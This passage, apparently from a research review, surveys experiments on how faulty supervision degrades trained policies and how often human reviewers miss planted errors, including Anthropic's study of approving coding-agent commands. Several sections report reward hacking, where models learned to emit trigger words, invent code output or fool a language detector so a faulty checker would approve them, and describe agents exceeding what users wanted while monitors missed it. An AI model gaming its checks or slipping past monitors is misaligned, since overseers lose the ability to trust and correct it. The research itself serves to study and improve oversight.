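Researchers have trained policies on supervision with known faults and measured how the policies perform, to find which errors do the most damage. They usually simulate the human supervisor with a program, so they can set the error rate exactly and compare every answer with a known correct one.

### Simulated teachers for simulated robots

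*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is an early benchmark of this kind. A simulated teacher compares two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn more reward. The robots have to walk on two or four legs, press a button or sweep an object into a hole.

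Lee and colleagues had one perfect teacher and five flawed ones compare pairs of clips. The first flawed teacher answered noisily, with most of its errors on clips of similar quality. The second flipped a random 10% of its answers, and the third gave more weight to the end of each clip. The fourth skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, and the fifth called near-ties equal. Policies trained by the first two flawed teachers often performed badly. Skipping pairs and declaring ties did little harm, and on the four-legged robot both could produce better policies than perfect answers. A forced choice between two almost equal clips may teach the reward model that a trivial difference matters.

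Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, reran most of these teachers with PEBBLE, the better of the two learning methods in B-Pref. They also tried higher rates of flipped answers and proposed their own method, RIME, to filter out the flipped answers. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 for the walking robots and success rates for the robot arm.

| Teacher and method | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Button | Hammer |
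|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, PEBBLE | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Calls near-ties equal, PEBBLE | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips poor pairs, PEBBLE | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Favours the end of the clip, PEBBLE | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| Flips 30% of answers, PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Flips 30% of answers, RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Scores varied a lot between runs, so the first four rows are hard to tell apart. Flipping 30% of the answers clearly hurt performance on every task. With 10% flipped, PEBBLE still scored 749 on the two-legged walker and pressed the button 93% of the time.

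RIME compares each answer with its reward model's prediction. It drops answers to which the model assigns a low probability, and reverses those with a probability below 1 in 1,000. This can work because a neural network tends to learn general patterns before it memorises individual errors, so early in training an answer that contradicts the model is more likely to be wrong.

The recovery was incomplete on the four-legged walker, where RIME scored 678 with a perfect teacher and 301 with 30% of answers flipped. The recovery also depended on extra labels. Cheng and colleagues supplied two to four times as many labels when 30% of answers were flipped as when 10% were. When they gave RIME only the smaller number, it scored 493 and 117 on the walkers and succeeded 39% of the time with the button and 2% with the hammer. PEBBLE had done about as well on the walkers with twice as many labels. Filtering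 therefore reduced the harm from random errors, but a developer would still need more labels.

Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no training in robotics compare clips of a simulated one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a scoring rule experts had written, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from only 100 answers, and PEBBLE did much worse. Some disagreements may have been differences of taste, since the students knew only that the robot should do a backflip.

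### The same error rate with a different pattern

RIME's filter should struggle if the errors themselves form a pattern, because the reward model can learn the pattern and then treat the wrong answers as normal. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by keeping the error rate fixed and changing which answers were wrong. These are some of RIME's average scores with 30% of answers wrong:

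| Where the errors fell | Two-legged walker | Running cheetah | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On clips with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On clips that differed greatly in joint force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| On pairs where the reward model was least certain | 498 | 182 | 195 |

All three error patterns did more damage than random errors on the cheetah and the four-legged walker, but less on the two-legged walker. Li and colleagues suggest that errors on clips with large differences in force can be easy to filter out because the wrong answers share an obvious feature.

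The full study covered eight patterns at four error rates from 10% to 40%. Patterned errors gave a lower average score than random ones in 30 of 32 comparisons on the cheetah, 24 of 32 on the four-legged walker and 11 of 32 on the two-legged one. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs in each average. The study supports the view that patterned errors tend to be worse than random ones, but the two-legged robot is a large exception.

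These scores reflect both the harm from wrong answers and the failure of a filter designed for random errors. Li and colleagues also tried three learning methods that have no filter. Across the error patterns and rates, RIME did not come first in 94% of cases on the cheetah, 63% on the two-legged walker and 56% on the four-legged one. A filter that helps with random errors may be worse than no filter when the errors have a pattern.

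Patterned errors can also do little harm. Li and colleagues had an AI model that reads images compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The model chose wrongly 46% of the time, mostly between pictures that looked alike, yet the policy trained on its choices scored −201, where zero is perfect. A policy trained with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. The AI model could still tell an upright pole from a falling one, the comparison that mattered. In a single run with a larger model that erred 7% of the time, the policy scored worse with the model's errors (−158) than with random ones (−22).

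### Comparisons of written replies

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran a similar comparison on text. They trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and reply in conversations, using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that skips the reward model. A larger model supplied the answers treated as correct. To introduce errors, the researchers flipped some answers at random, made others more likely to be wrong when two replies were close in quality, and derived others from scores with random noise added.

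At equal error rates, the three kinds of error did similar harm. Gao and colleagues measured how often the trained model's replies beat those of the original model. Below a 30% error rate, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of answers wrong, training still improved the model.

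Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, obtained a different result. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, after swapping 30% of the labels. Wu swapped labels on random pairs in one version, the clearest pairs in another and the most ambiguous pairs in a third, then compared each reward model's choices with those of a model trained on the original labels. For the smaller of two models, the choices differed on 20% of test pairs after random swaps, 23% after swaps on clear pairs and 40% after swaps on ambiguous pairs.

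Gao and colleagues and Wu both put errors on close pairs, but only Wu found that this made the errors more harmful. This is probably because Gao and colleagues made the labels on close pairs less reliable without making wrong answers more common than right ones, whereas Wu swapped every label in the ambiguous group, so all the labels there were wrong. One of the most damaging patterns for Li and colleagues' cheetah also made every answer wrong on a particular group of pairs, those where the reward model was least certain. These results fit the earlier argument that errors become much more harmful once they outnumber correct labels on a recognisable kind of item.

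When 50 people relabeled a sample of the pairs from Wu's experiment, they agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. Some of the label swaps on ambiguous pairs may therefore have corrected errors.

With 10% of labels swapped at random, the smaller reward model's accuracy on the usual test fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but its choices changed on 11% of pairs. Many of those changes must have turned wrong choices into right ones, offsetting new errors in the accuracy figure.

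Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. A reward model trained with half its labels swapped picked replies no better than random ones when scored by the model trained on the original labels. The scores it gave its own picks still rose as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

Random errors also strengthened the reward model's preference for longer replies. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. Random errors weaken the evidence about quality, and the reward model then seems to rely more on simple cues. Both correlations are modest, but a reward model can evidently come to favour long replies even if annotators' mistakes are unrelated to length.

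*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces such biases from reward models back to their training data. The models relied too much on superficial features, and the preferred and rejected replies in the data differed in those features. After further training on pairs that isolated a feature, the average gap between the models' preferences and people's shrank by 6.9%, so most of it remained. The study connects bias in the labels to bias in the reward model, but does not compare the harm from biased labels with the harm from an equal number of random errors.

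A consistent error can also be harmless if it leaves the order of the replies unchanged. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), annotators' labels show which reply is better and by how much. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 84.3% to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. Shifting the ratings consistently made almost no difference. An annotator who calls every slight improvement "much better" may therefore do little damage as long as they choose the right reply.

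Some training methods are presented as resistant to wrong labels, but a higher score under noise can overstate that resistance if the method also scores higher without the noise. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of labels lowered the accuracy of ordinary DPO from 63.6% to 55.2%, and that of a modified version, Dr. DPO, from 66.2% to 58.8%. Dr. DPO led by 2.6 points without the flipped labels and 3.6 points with them, so only about one point of its advantage came from resisting the errors.

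### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

The experiments above used comparisons. For supervisors who approve or reject single actions, the closest training experiments use automatic checkers instead of people. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models to add and subtract decimals. They rewarded each answer that a checker accepted, and deliberately built faults into the checker.

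Random errors, at rates of 20% or 50% on either right or wrong answers, mostly slowed learning without changing the final result much. Consistent wrong approvals were far more harmful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports one experiment in which the model ended up solving 85.6% of problems with a correct checker, 64.3% with a checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python".

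The two words had different effects because the models learned the behaviour that usually goes with each word. A model that opened with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic much as before, while a model that wrote "python" produced code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues could partly predict the damage from how often a trigger appeared at the start of training and whether the answers that contained it were better or worse than average. Triggers that accompanied bad answers led to collapse if they were common and tended to disappear if they were rare.

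The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. Training stalled because nearly every answer earned a reward after about 50 steps. The researchers then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors in only one direction. The result was worse, apparently because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

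Wrong rejections did much less harm, even when there were far more of them. Egashira and colleagues made a checker reject every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. The other inserted odd repetitions that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models learned the arithmetic, but it took them longer.

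If the same holds for human supervisors, approving one recognisable kind of bad action could harm a policy more than rejecting many good ones. This has a limit, because a model cannot always work around a wrong rejection. If a checker rejected every answer on one topic, the model would have nothing to learn from on that topic.

Occasional correct checking helped, but how much it helped depended on the fault. Using a perfect checker at one step in ten was enough to rescue training that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. For a company, this could be the difference between asking an expert to review a small sample and asking one to review half the work.

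Gupta and Joshi found similar collapses when nobody had planted the fault. In one study, an AI judge gave credit to replies that began as if they were about to reason, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Wrong approvals don't always cause a collapse. In another study, programming tests passed some wrong programs, which raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

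Random errors can also do serious harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model scored 72% on a mathematics test when rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors. A model from another family collapsed when 30% were flipped. In a programming experiment, random wrong approvals did slightly more harm than random wrong rejections when the two faulty checkers were equally informative. The trained models scored 14.6 and 16.0 respectively, compared with 20.8 with a correct checker.

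### Corrections that teach too much

A person who corrects a robot by hand gives it a short, partial demonstration. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied what happens when part of that demonstration is unintentional. For example, if a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table, someone might pull the arm down and accidentally tilt the cup. The robot could then wrongly learn that people prefer the cup to be tilted.

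The robot in this study chose its path by giving weights to features such as the cup's height and angle. After each pull, it estimated the path the person wanted and compared that path with its own. Under the first of two rules, it adjusted every weight in proportion to how much that feature had changed. Under the second, it adjusted only the weight of the feature that had changed most. If a pull changed the height by 0.4 and the angle by 0.1, on scales from 0 to 1, the robot would adjust both weights under the first rule but only the height weight under the second.

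Losey and colleagues first simulated a person who wanted the cup nearer the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. When the robot updated all features at once, the person had to correct it at an average of 5.24 time steps, sometimes to undo what it had wrongly learned. Updating one feature at a time cut the average by about a third, to 3.56. When the simulated person pulled accurately, the two update rules worked equally well.

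Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm. When the robot updated one feature at a time, fewer corrections moved its weights in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. When both the height and the angle were wrong at the start, the robot's final weights were also closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the angle but left the height less accurate. It made no significant difference to how long people spent correcting the robot or how hard they pushed.

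The mixed result makes sense if an accidental change is sometimes larger than the intended one. If a pull meant to correct the height changes it by 0.4 but accidentally changes the angle by 0.5, the rule discards the height correction and the robot learns only from the change in angle. The rule also needs a short list of features that the robot can measure separately, which a neural network trained on camera images would not have.

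### How far the results allow a ranking

The comparisons within each study only partly rank the types of error by harm. Wrong approvals that a policy could learn to trigger did more harm than random errors. Wrong rejections that it could avoid did about as much harm as random errors, or less. Wrong labels concentrated in one kind of comparison were usually worse than the same number spread at random, though the two-legged walker was the main exception. Skipped questions, declared ties and consistent shifts in ratings did little harm.

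Ranking the types of error by harm across studies would be much less reliable. Flipping 30% of answers ruined most of the robot policies trained with PEBBLE but did fairly little harm to Gao and colleagues' language models. The robots learned from scratch, while the language models could already write a passable summary. Unintended corrections cannot be ranked because Losey and colleagues changed the learning rule and kept the type of error the same. Poor demonstrations cannot be ranked either, because none of these experiments varied a demonstrator's skill.

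### Simulated errors and human ones

Human mistakes often depend on the item being judged, but random flips, the simplest simulated errors, do not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, for example, expect strain to have its effects mainly on prompts where an annotator's condition affects their judgement. An experiment that flips labels at random will therefore tend to underestimate the harm from a real team with the same overall error rate, though it may overestimate the harm if the team errs only on near-ties. Many of the simulations did tie errors to particular kinds of item, but the researchers did not base those patterns on measurements of human mistakes.

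Simulated teachers usually keep the same error rate throughout training, whereas a real checker's error rate can rise as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which an AI checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. None of these experiments measured whether people's error rates rise in the same way.

Real labels avoid both problems, but researchers don't know which ones are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) looked for human labels that conflicted with a model's output and found them in 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a set of summaries. The researchers reversed all of these labels and trained new policies with DPO. The policies improved more than those trained on the original labels, which suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced. Many of the reversed labels may still have been right, so the percentages don't measure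 how many labels were wrong.

A more realistic simulation would use a separate error rate for each kind of item, such as invented sources or quoted insults. To measure those rates, researchers would have to give real annotators items with known faults and count the faults they miss.

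## Tests of people on planted errors

A *planted error* is a fault that researchers put into the material on purpose. Because they know the right answer and how many chances people had to miss the error, they can calculate a human error probability (HEP) directly. The method suits annotators, supervisors who approve an agent's actions, and people who judge AI outputs. Demonstrators are harder to test this way because they produce the material instead of checking it.

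### How a planted-error test works

The researcher starts with sound items, alters some of them so that each contains one known fault, and mixes them with the rest. The people being tested don't know which items are faulty. The faulty items give the miss rate and the sound ones give the false-alarm rate.

Planted errors are hard to make. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single fault, to test AI systems that check notes against a recording of the consultation. When they tried to delete every trace of a fact from a note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. If a note that still contained the fact were used in a test, a reviewer who correctly reported no omission would be marked wrong.

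Items without planted errors also need checking, because they may contain real ones. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts, and the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. If a test treats such a note as error-free, a reviewer who spots a real error in it is scored as raising a false alarm.

Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. One of the AI checkers flagged 36.9% of notes with a planted omission and 6.2% of sound notes. On real notes from commercial products, it flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission and 44.2% of those in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong. Real notes tended to lack several facts at once, which gave the checker more to flag. Human reviewers' results could also differ between planted and real faults for this reason.

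### The ability to detect faults and the readiness to report them

A reviewer who rejects everything never misses a fault. *Signal detection theory* therefore separately measures how well a person can tell faulty items from sound ones and how readily they call an item faulty.

Suppose that each command our coding agent wants to run gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Damaging commands give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects any command that seems more dangerous than some cut-off. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the centres of the curves is

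d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of damaging commands the reviewer rejects and F is the share of harmless ones. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means a better ability to tell the two groups apart. The position of the cut-off is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

and a higher value means that the reviewer is more reluctant to reject.

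| Reviewer | Damaging commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Second | 90% | 16% | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| Third | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 |

The first reviewer has the error rates we used earlier. The second misses far fewer damaging commands, but only because this reviewer rejects commands more readily, not because of any greater skill at recognising damaging ones. If 20 commands in 1,000 are damaging, the second reviewer stops about three more of them than the first and wrongly rejects about 108 more harmless ones. The third reviewer is better at telling damaging commands from harmless ones.

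An employer could turn the first reviewer into the second just by asking for more caution. According to Pandey and colleagues, the classic ways to move the cut-off are to change how common the two kinds of item are, or how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. Getting a reviewer to perform like the third would probably take training or better information about what each command does.

Fox and colleagues think a detection rate can't be interpreted without a false-alarm rate. One of their AI checkers, used in the most obvious way, flagged 98.7% of the notes that were sound. Many tests of people report only misses, so readers can't tell whether the people were poor at recognising faults or just reluctant to object.

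### Annotators and the order of the items

Pandey and colleagues, who recommended reordering posts to prevent slips, tested whether order affects human annotators. In the laboratory, three graduate students sorted 800 posts about a hurricane into four categories. Fewer students recognised an example of a category when they had seen more posts since the previous example, and none did after the longest gaps.

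However, there were few long gaps, and the students differed a lot. Two of them agreed well (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the third agreed with the others only moderately (0.48 and 0.46). The researchers also treated the posts' existing labels, which came from online workers, as correct, so some of the students' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

The second experiment used online workers and a much shorter sequence of posts. The researchers focused on the rarest category, posts about people affected by the disaster. In one sequence, designed to produce slips, these posts came fourth and sixth and then only at the very end. In the other, designed to show how people learn a category, the posts came at equal intervals.

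| Sequence | People | Errors on first example | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gap before the third example | 44 | 32% | 18% | 48% |
| Equal gaps | 38 | 13% | 25% | 18% |

The rise to 48% after the long gap was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Tiredness is an unlikely explanation after so few posts, and people who saw the equally spaced sequence made far fewer errors towards its end. The researchers also rotated the three posts between the three positions, so a harder final post doesn't explain the rise.

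In the second sequence, the researchers expected errors to fall as people learned the category, but errors rose and then fell, and the difference between the third example and the first two was not significant (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore supports the idea that people get worse at recognizing a category they haven't seen for a while, but it doesn't show how many examples they need to learn it.

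Pandey and colleagues then asked whether a better order would improve a classifier trained on the labels. They tested this with a simulated annotator whose error rates were based partly on the online experiment. In one version, its chance of error was about 22% right after an example of the category and 37% twenty steps later. Their scheduling method held back posts from categories that had been appearing too often or that seemed to confuse the classifier. On posts from three hurricanes, the resulting classifiers did better than those trained on a random selection or on the posts classified with the least confidence. When the simulated annotator made no errors, the three methods did about equally well.

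The researchers showed the improvement only in graphs, without giving its size. The test also favoured their method, because they built the scheduler and the simulated annotator on similar assumptions about how people forget a category. They did not test the schedule on real annotators.

### Judging answers from an AI that is usually right

People who check an AI's answers often know that most of them are correct. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines how this knowledge affects their judgement. The AI made the errors itself, but the researchers chose the questions so that exactly one answer in four was wrong, which lets us count misses and false alarms much as in a planted-error test.

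In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, discussed the question with an older OpenAI model, and then gave a final answer. Before the discussion they were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, but the model alone would have scored 75%.

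Participants did worse than the model because they rejected more of its correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong (37.5%). Their overall score of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers. Correct answers were three times as common as wrong ones, so this came to about 100 answers.

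The 37.5% overstates how well people did. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found 20 in which the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In four others, the participant seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant and happened to be correct. People had noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its responses in only 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors.

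The second study gave people more time and better evidence. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 similar questions. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of points to research. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%.

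Doing research online made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and someone who verifies several of them may then trust the conclusion too.

The participants knew no Lojban and the AI was right three times in four, so it made sense for them to usually accept its answers. But 20 minutes of research should have lowered their confidence in the wrong answers, and it didn't. Some of the questions may have been too hard to settle online. However, ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen one. Two others did very badly. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this is only a hint that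 seeing the AI's answer first can hold back a good researcher.

Experts also miss planted errors. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 participants failed to deal adequately with each error, and physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Because the physicians' job was to send good replies rather than hunt for mistakes, the test is more like ordinary work than one in which people know they are looking for faults.

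Those physicians missed omissions about as often as false statements, but the AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were much worse at detecting omissions. Eight designs scored a faulty note lower than its sound version 79 to 94% of the time when the faulty note contained a false or added statement, but only 50 to 63% of the time when something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. A company that uses one of these checkers to back up its reviewers would therefore get little help with omissions.

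Other published detection rates for people are higher, though the tasks were easier. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another study, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports, which a reader can often detect from the sentence alone. They caught 61.8% on average, and individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%.

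### Approving a coding agent's commands

The closest test to our invented reviewer comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user to approve most commands before running them. In August 2026 the company announced that an automatic check would replace these requests by default for many customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the automatic check with user approval.

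Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the system replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run even if the tester clicked "approve".

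The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The automatic check, a classifier built on a language model, blocked 937 (89%). The testers' miss rate of 86.4% is more than three times the 27% we estimated with HEART for our reviewer.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people and don't track any one person's decline. Anthropic doesn't explain how the firm chose when to show the command. If slower or more careful testers saw fewer requests, that could explain part of the difference.

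Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, their d′ was about 0.8, a weak ability to recognise danger. If they rejected 13.6%, their d′ was zero, meaning they rejected harmless commands as often as dangerous ones. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of those misses, the classifier identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

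In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, which is plausible, but the approval rate doesn't measure how often they make mistakes, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who rejected 3% of commands at random would miss nearly every dangerous one, yet would have the same approval rate as a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command plus 2.9% of the others because they were badly written. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which commands were dangerous.

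Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and an agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more work. Anthropic advertises in the post that customers who use the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for the company's interest to explain all of it, but the design may have favoured the classifier. Testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

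The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting of a test, but users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

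By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. A miss rate for commands that people review does not include commands that run without review.

### Fading attention, rare faults and trust in machines

Psychologists had studied three likely reasons for such results long before anyone supervised a coding agent.

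First, attention fades. During the Second World War, radar operators on long watches missed signals, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to measure the effect. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he described a test in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened only occasionally. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Most of the decline came early, so even a one-hour shift would include much of it.

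People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, as an airport screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Later work by Wolfe's group found that rarity mainly raises people's cut-off for answering "yes", so they miss more targets but give fewer false alarms.

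Researchers like to plant many faults so that they can collect enough data from fewer people, but people are more likely to find faults when there are more of them. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that a fair number of answers would be wrong. If a reviewer meets one fault in four during a test and one in 1,000 at work, the test will probably underestimate how often they miss faults at work. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a single command per session, but needed over a thousand testers.

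*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and pay too little attention to evidence against it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that flagged events needing a response and was usually right. The aid caused errors of both omission and commission. On the few occasions when it failed to flag an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that the recommendation was wrong.

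All three effects could have contributed to the 5% figure for Claude Code. After 50 harmless requests, a tester may be bored, may have learned that danger is rare, and may have come to trust the agent. Anthropic's experiment can't separate these effects. A break could relieve boredom, but it would not make dangerous commands more common or reduce the tester's trust in the agent.

### What reduces misses

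Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest performed nearly as well as they had at the start. Telling people after each signal whether they had caught it also largely prevented the decline that comes with fading attention. Either method would be easy to try with annotators. People who supervise AI agents seldom get such feedback, because usually nobody knows at the time whether an approval was wrong, but planted errors make it possible to give them some.

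Tests with planted errors can also help reviewers catch rare faults. Wolfe's group found that short bursts of searches with many targets, with feedback on each search, made people less likely to miss targets when they returned to searches where targets were rare. A company could similarly give its reviewers a few minutes of practice on a set of commands, half of them dangerous. Rarity mostly affects how much evidence people need before they report a target, so such practice should bring more false alarms as well as fewer misses.

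Attempts to reduce people's trust in the AI have had mixed results. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half the participants read the model's best arguments for both answers before the discussion. By the end, these participants had raised the odds they gave to the model's own answer about 2.9-fold, compared with 5-fold for the others. The group that read the arguments did better on questions the model had got wrong. Its overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the test planned in advance found no significant benefit.

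Other remedies had no measurable effect. A possible bonus of £6 made no significant difference in the first study. In the second study, people in a later wave earned $15 for each correct answer but still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after doing research. The list of points to research may have done harm, since people in the first wave who received it scored 72%, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would have led a layperson in a useful direction.

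Replacing an open question with a series of specific ones is more promising, though the evidence comes from AI checkers. Fox and colleagues found that rewording or repeating the question "is anything missing?" never produced useful detection on single notes. The best of the standard designs that gave a score caught 8.3% of omissions and flagged 6.5% of sound notes, a d′ of 0.1. A system that first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note caught 24.6% and flagged 2.7%, a d′ of 1.2. Human reviewers could work from the same kind of list, but it is unknown whether it would help them as much, since people did not share the AI checkers' particular weakness with omissions.

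The largest measured improvement came when Anthropic gave the job to a classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. Keeping the human reviewer as well would therefore have stopped only 6 more commands. The other figures in the table follow from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
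|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. If the testers had been as good at catching the classifier's misses as they were overall, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116 commands instead of 6. Neither had access to the other's decision, so they most likely missed the same commands because some commands looked harmless. In THERP's terms, the dependence between them was about 0.6, between high and complete, but this estimate is rough because it is based on six commands.

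People may catch more faults if they see fewer requests and more of those requests matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. The rejections suggest that people read the plans, but many are probably matters of preference, so they don't show that people catch more faults in plans. When its automatic check is on, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Dangerous commands should be much more common at that point than in ordinary use, and if the rarity effect carries over from searching images, people should be less likely to miss them. Anthropic's testers reviewed commands throughout a session, so the experiment does not show how well people do when the system asks them only at such moments.

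## Audits and incident records from systems in use

Planted errors show how often people miss faults that a researcher has chosen. To find real errors, researchers can audit finished work or study records of what went wrong in systems in use. An audit can produce an error rate because it includes correct items as well as wrong ones, whereas incident records contain only failures.

### Labels and tests that people checked again

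In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited the test sets of ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. A model flagged labels that conflicted with its predictions, and online workers then judged the flagged items. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten datasets, and about 6% in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The true rates are probably higher, because the workers checked only flagged labels, and a model can make the same mistakes as the annotators.

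Some of these errors were not the annotators' fault. The workers could answer that an image matched both its original label and the model's suggestion. If a photograph shows a dog with a ball and the dataset allows only one label, an annotator who chose "ball" did nothing wrong. Retraining the annotators would not remove this flaw because it is in the task.

Wrong labels in a test set lead developers to misjudge their models. According to *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), a study of annotators at Apple, correcting ImageNet's labels would move smaller models up the rankings.

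Flaws in the task can survive expert screening. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model receives a bug report and the code, and its fix has to pass hidden tests, which the software's developers wrote to check their own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of these problems, three to a problem, and kept 500.

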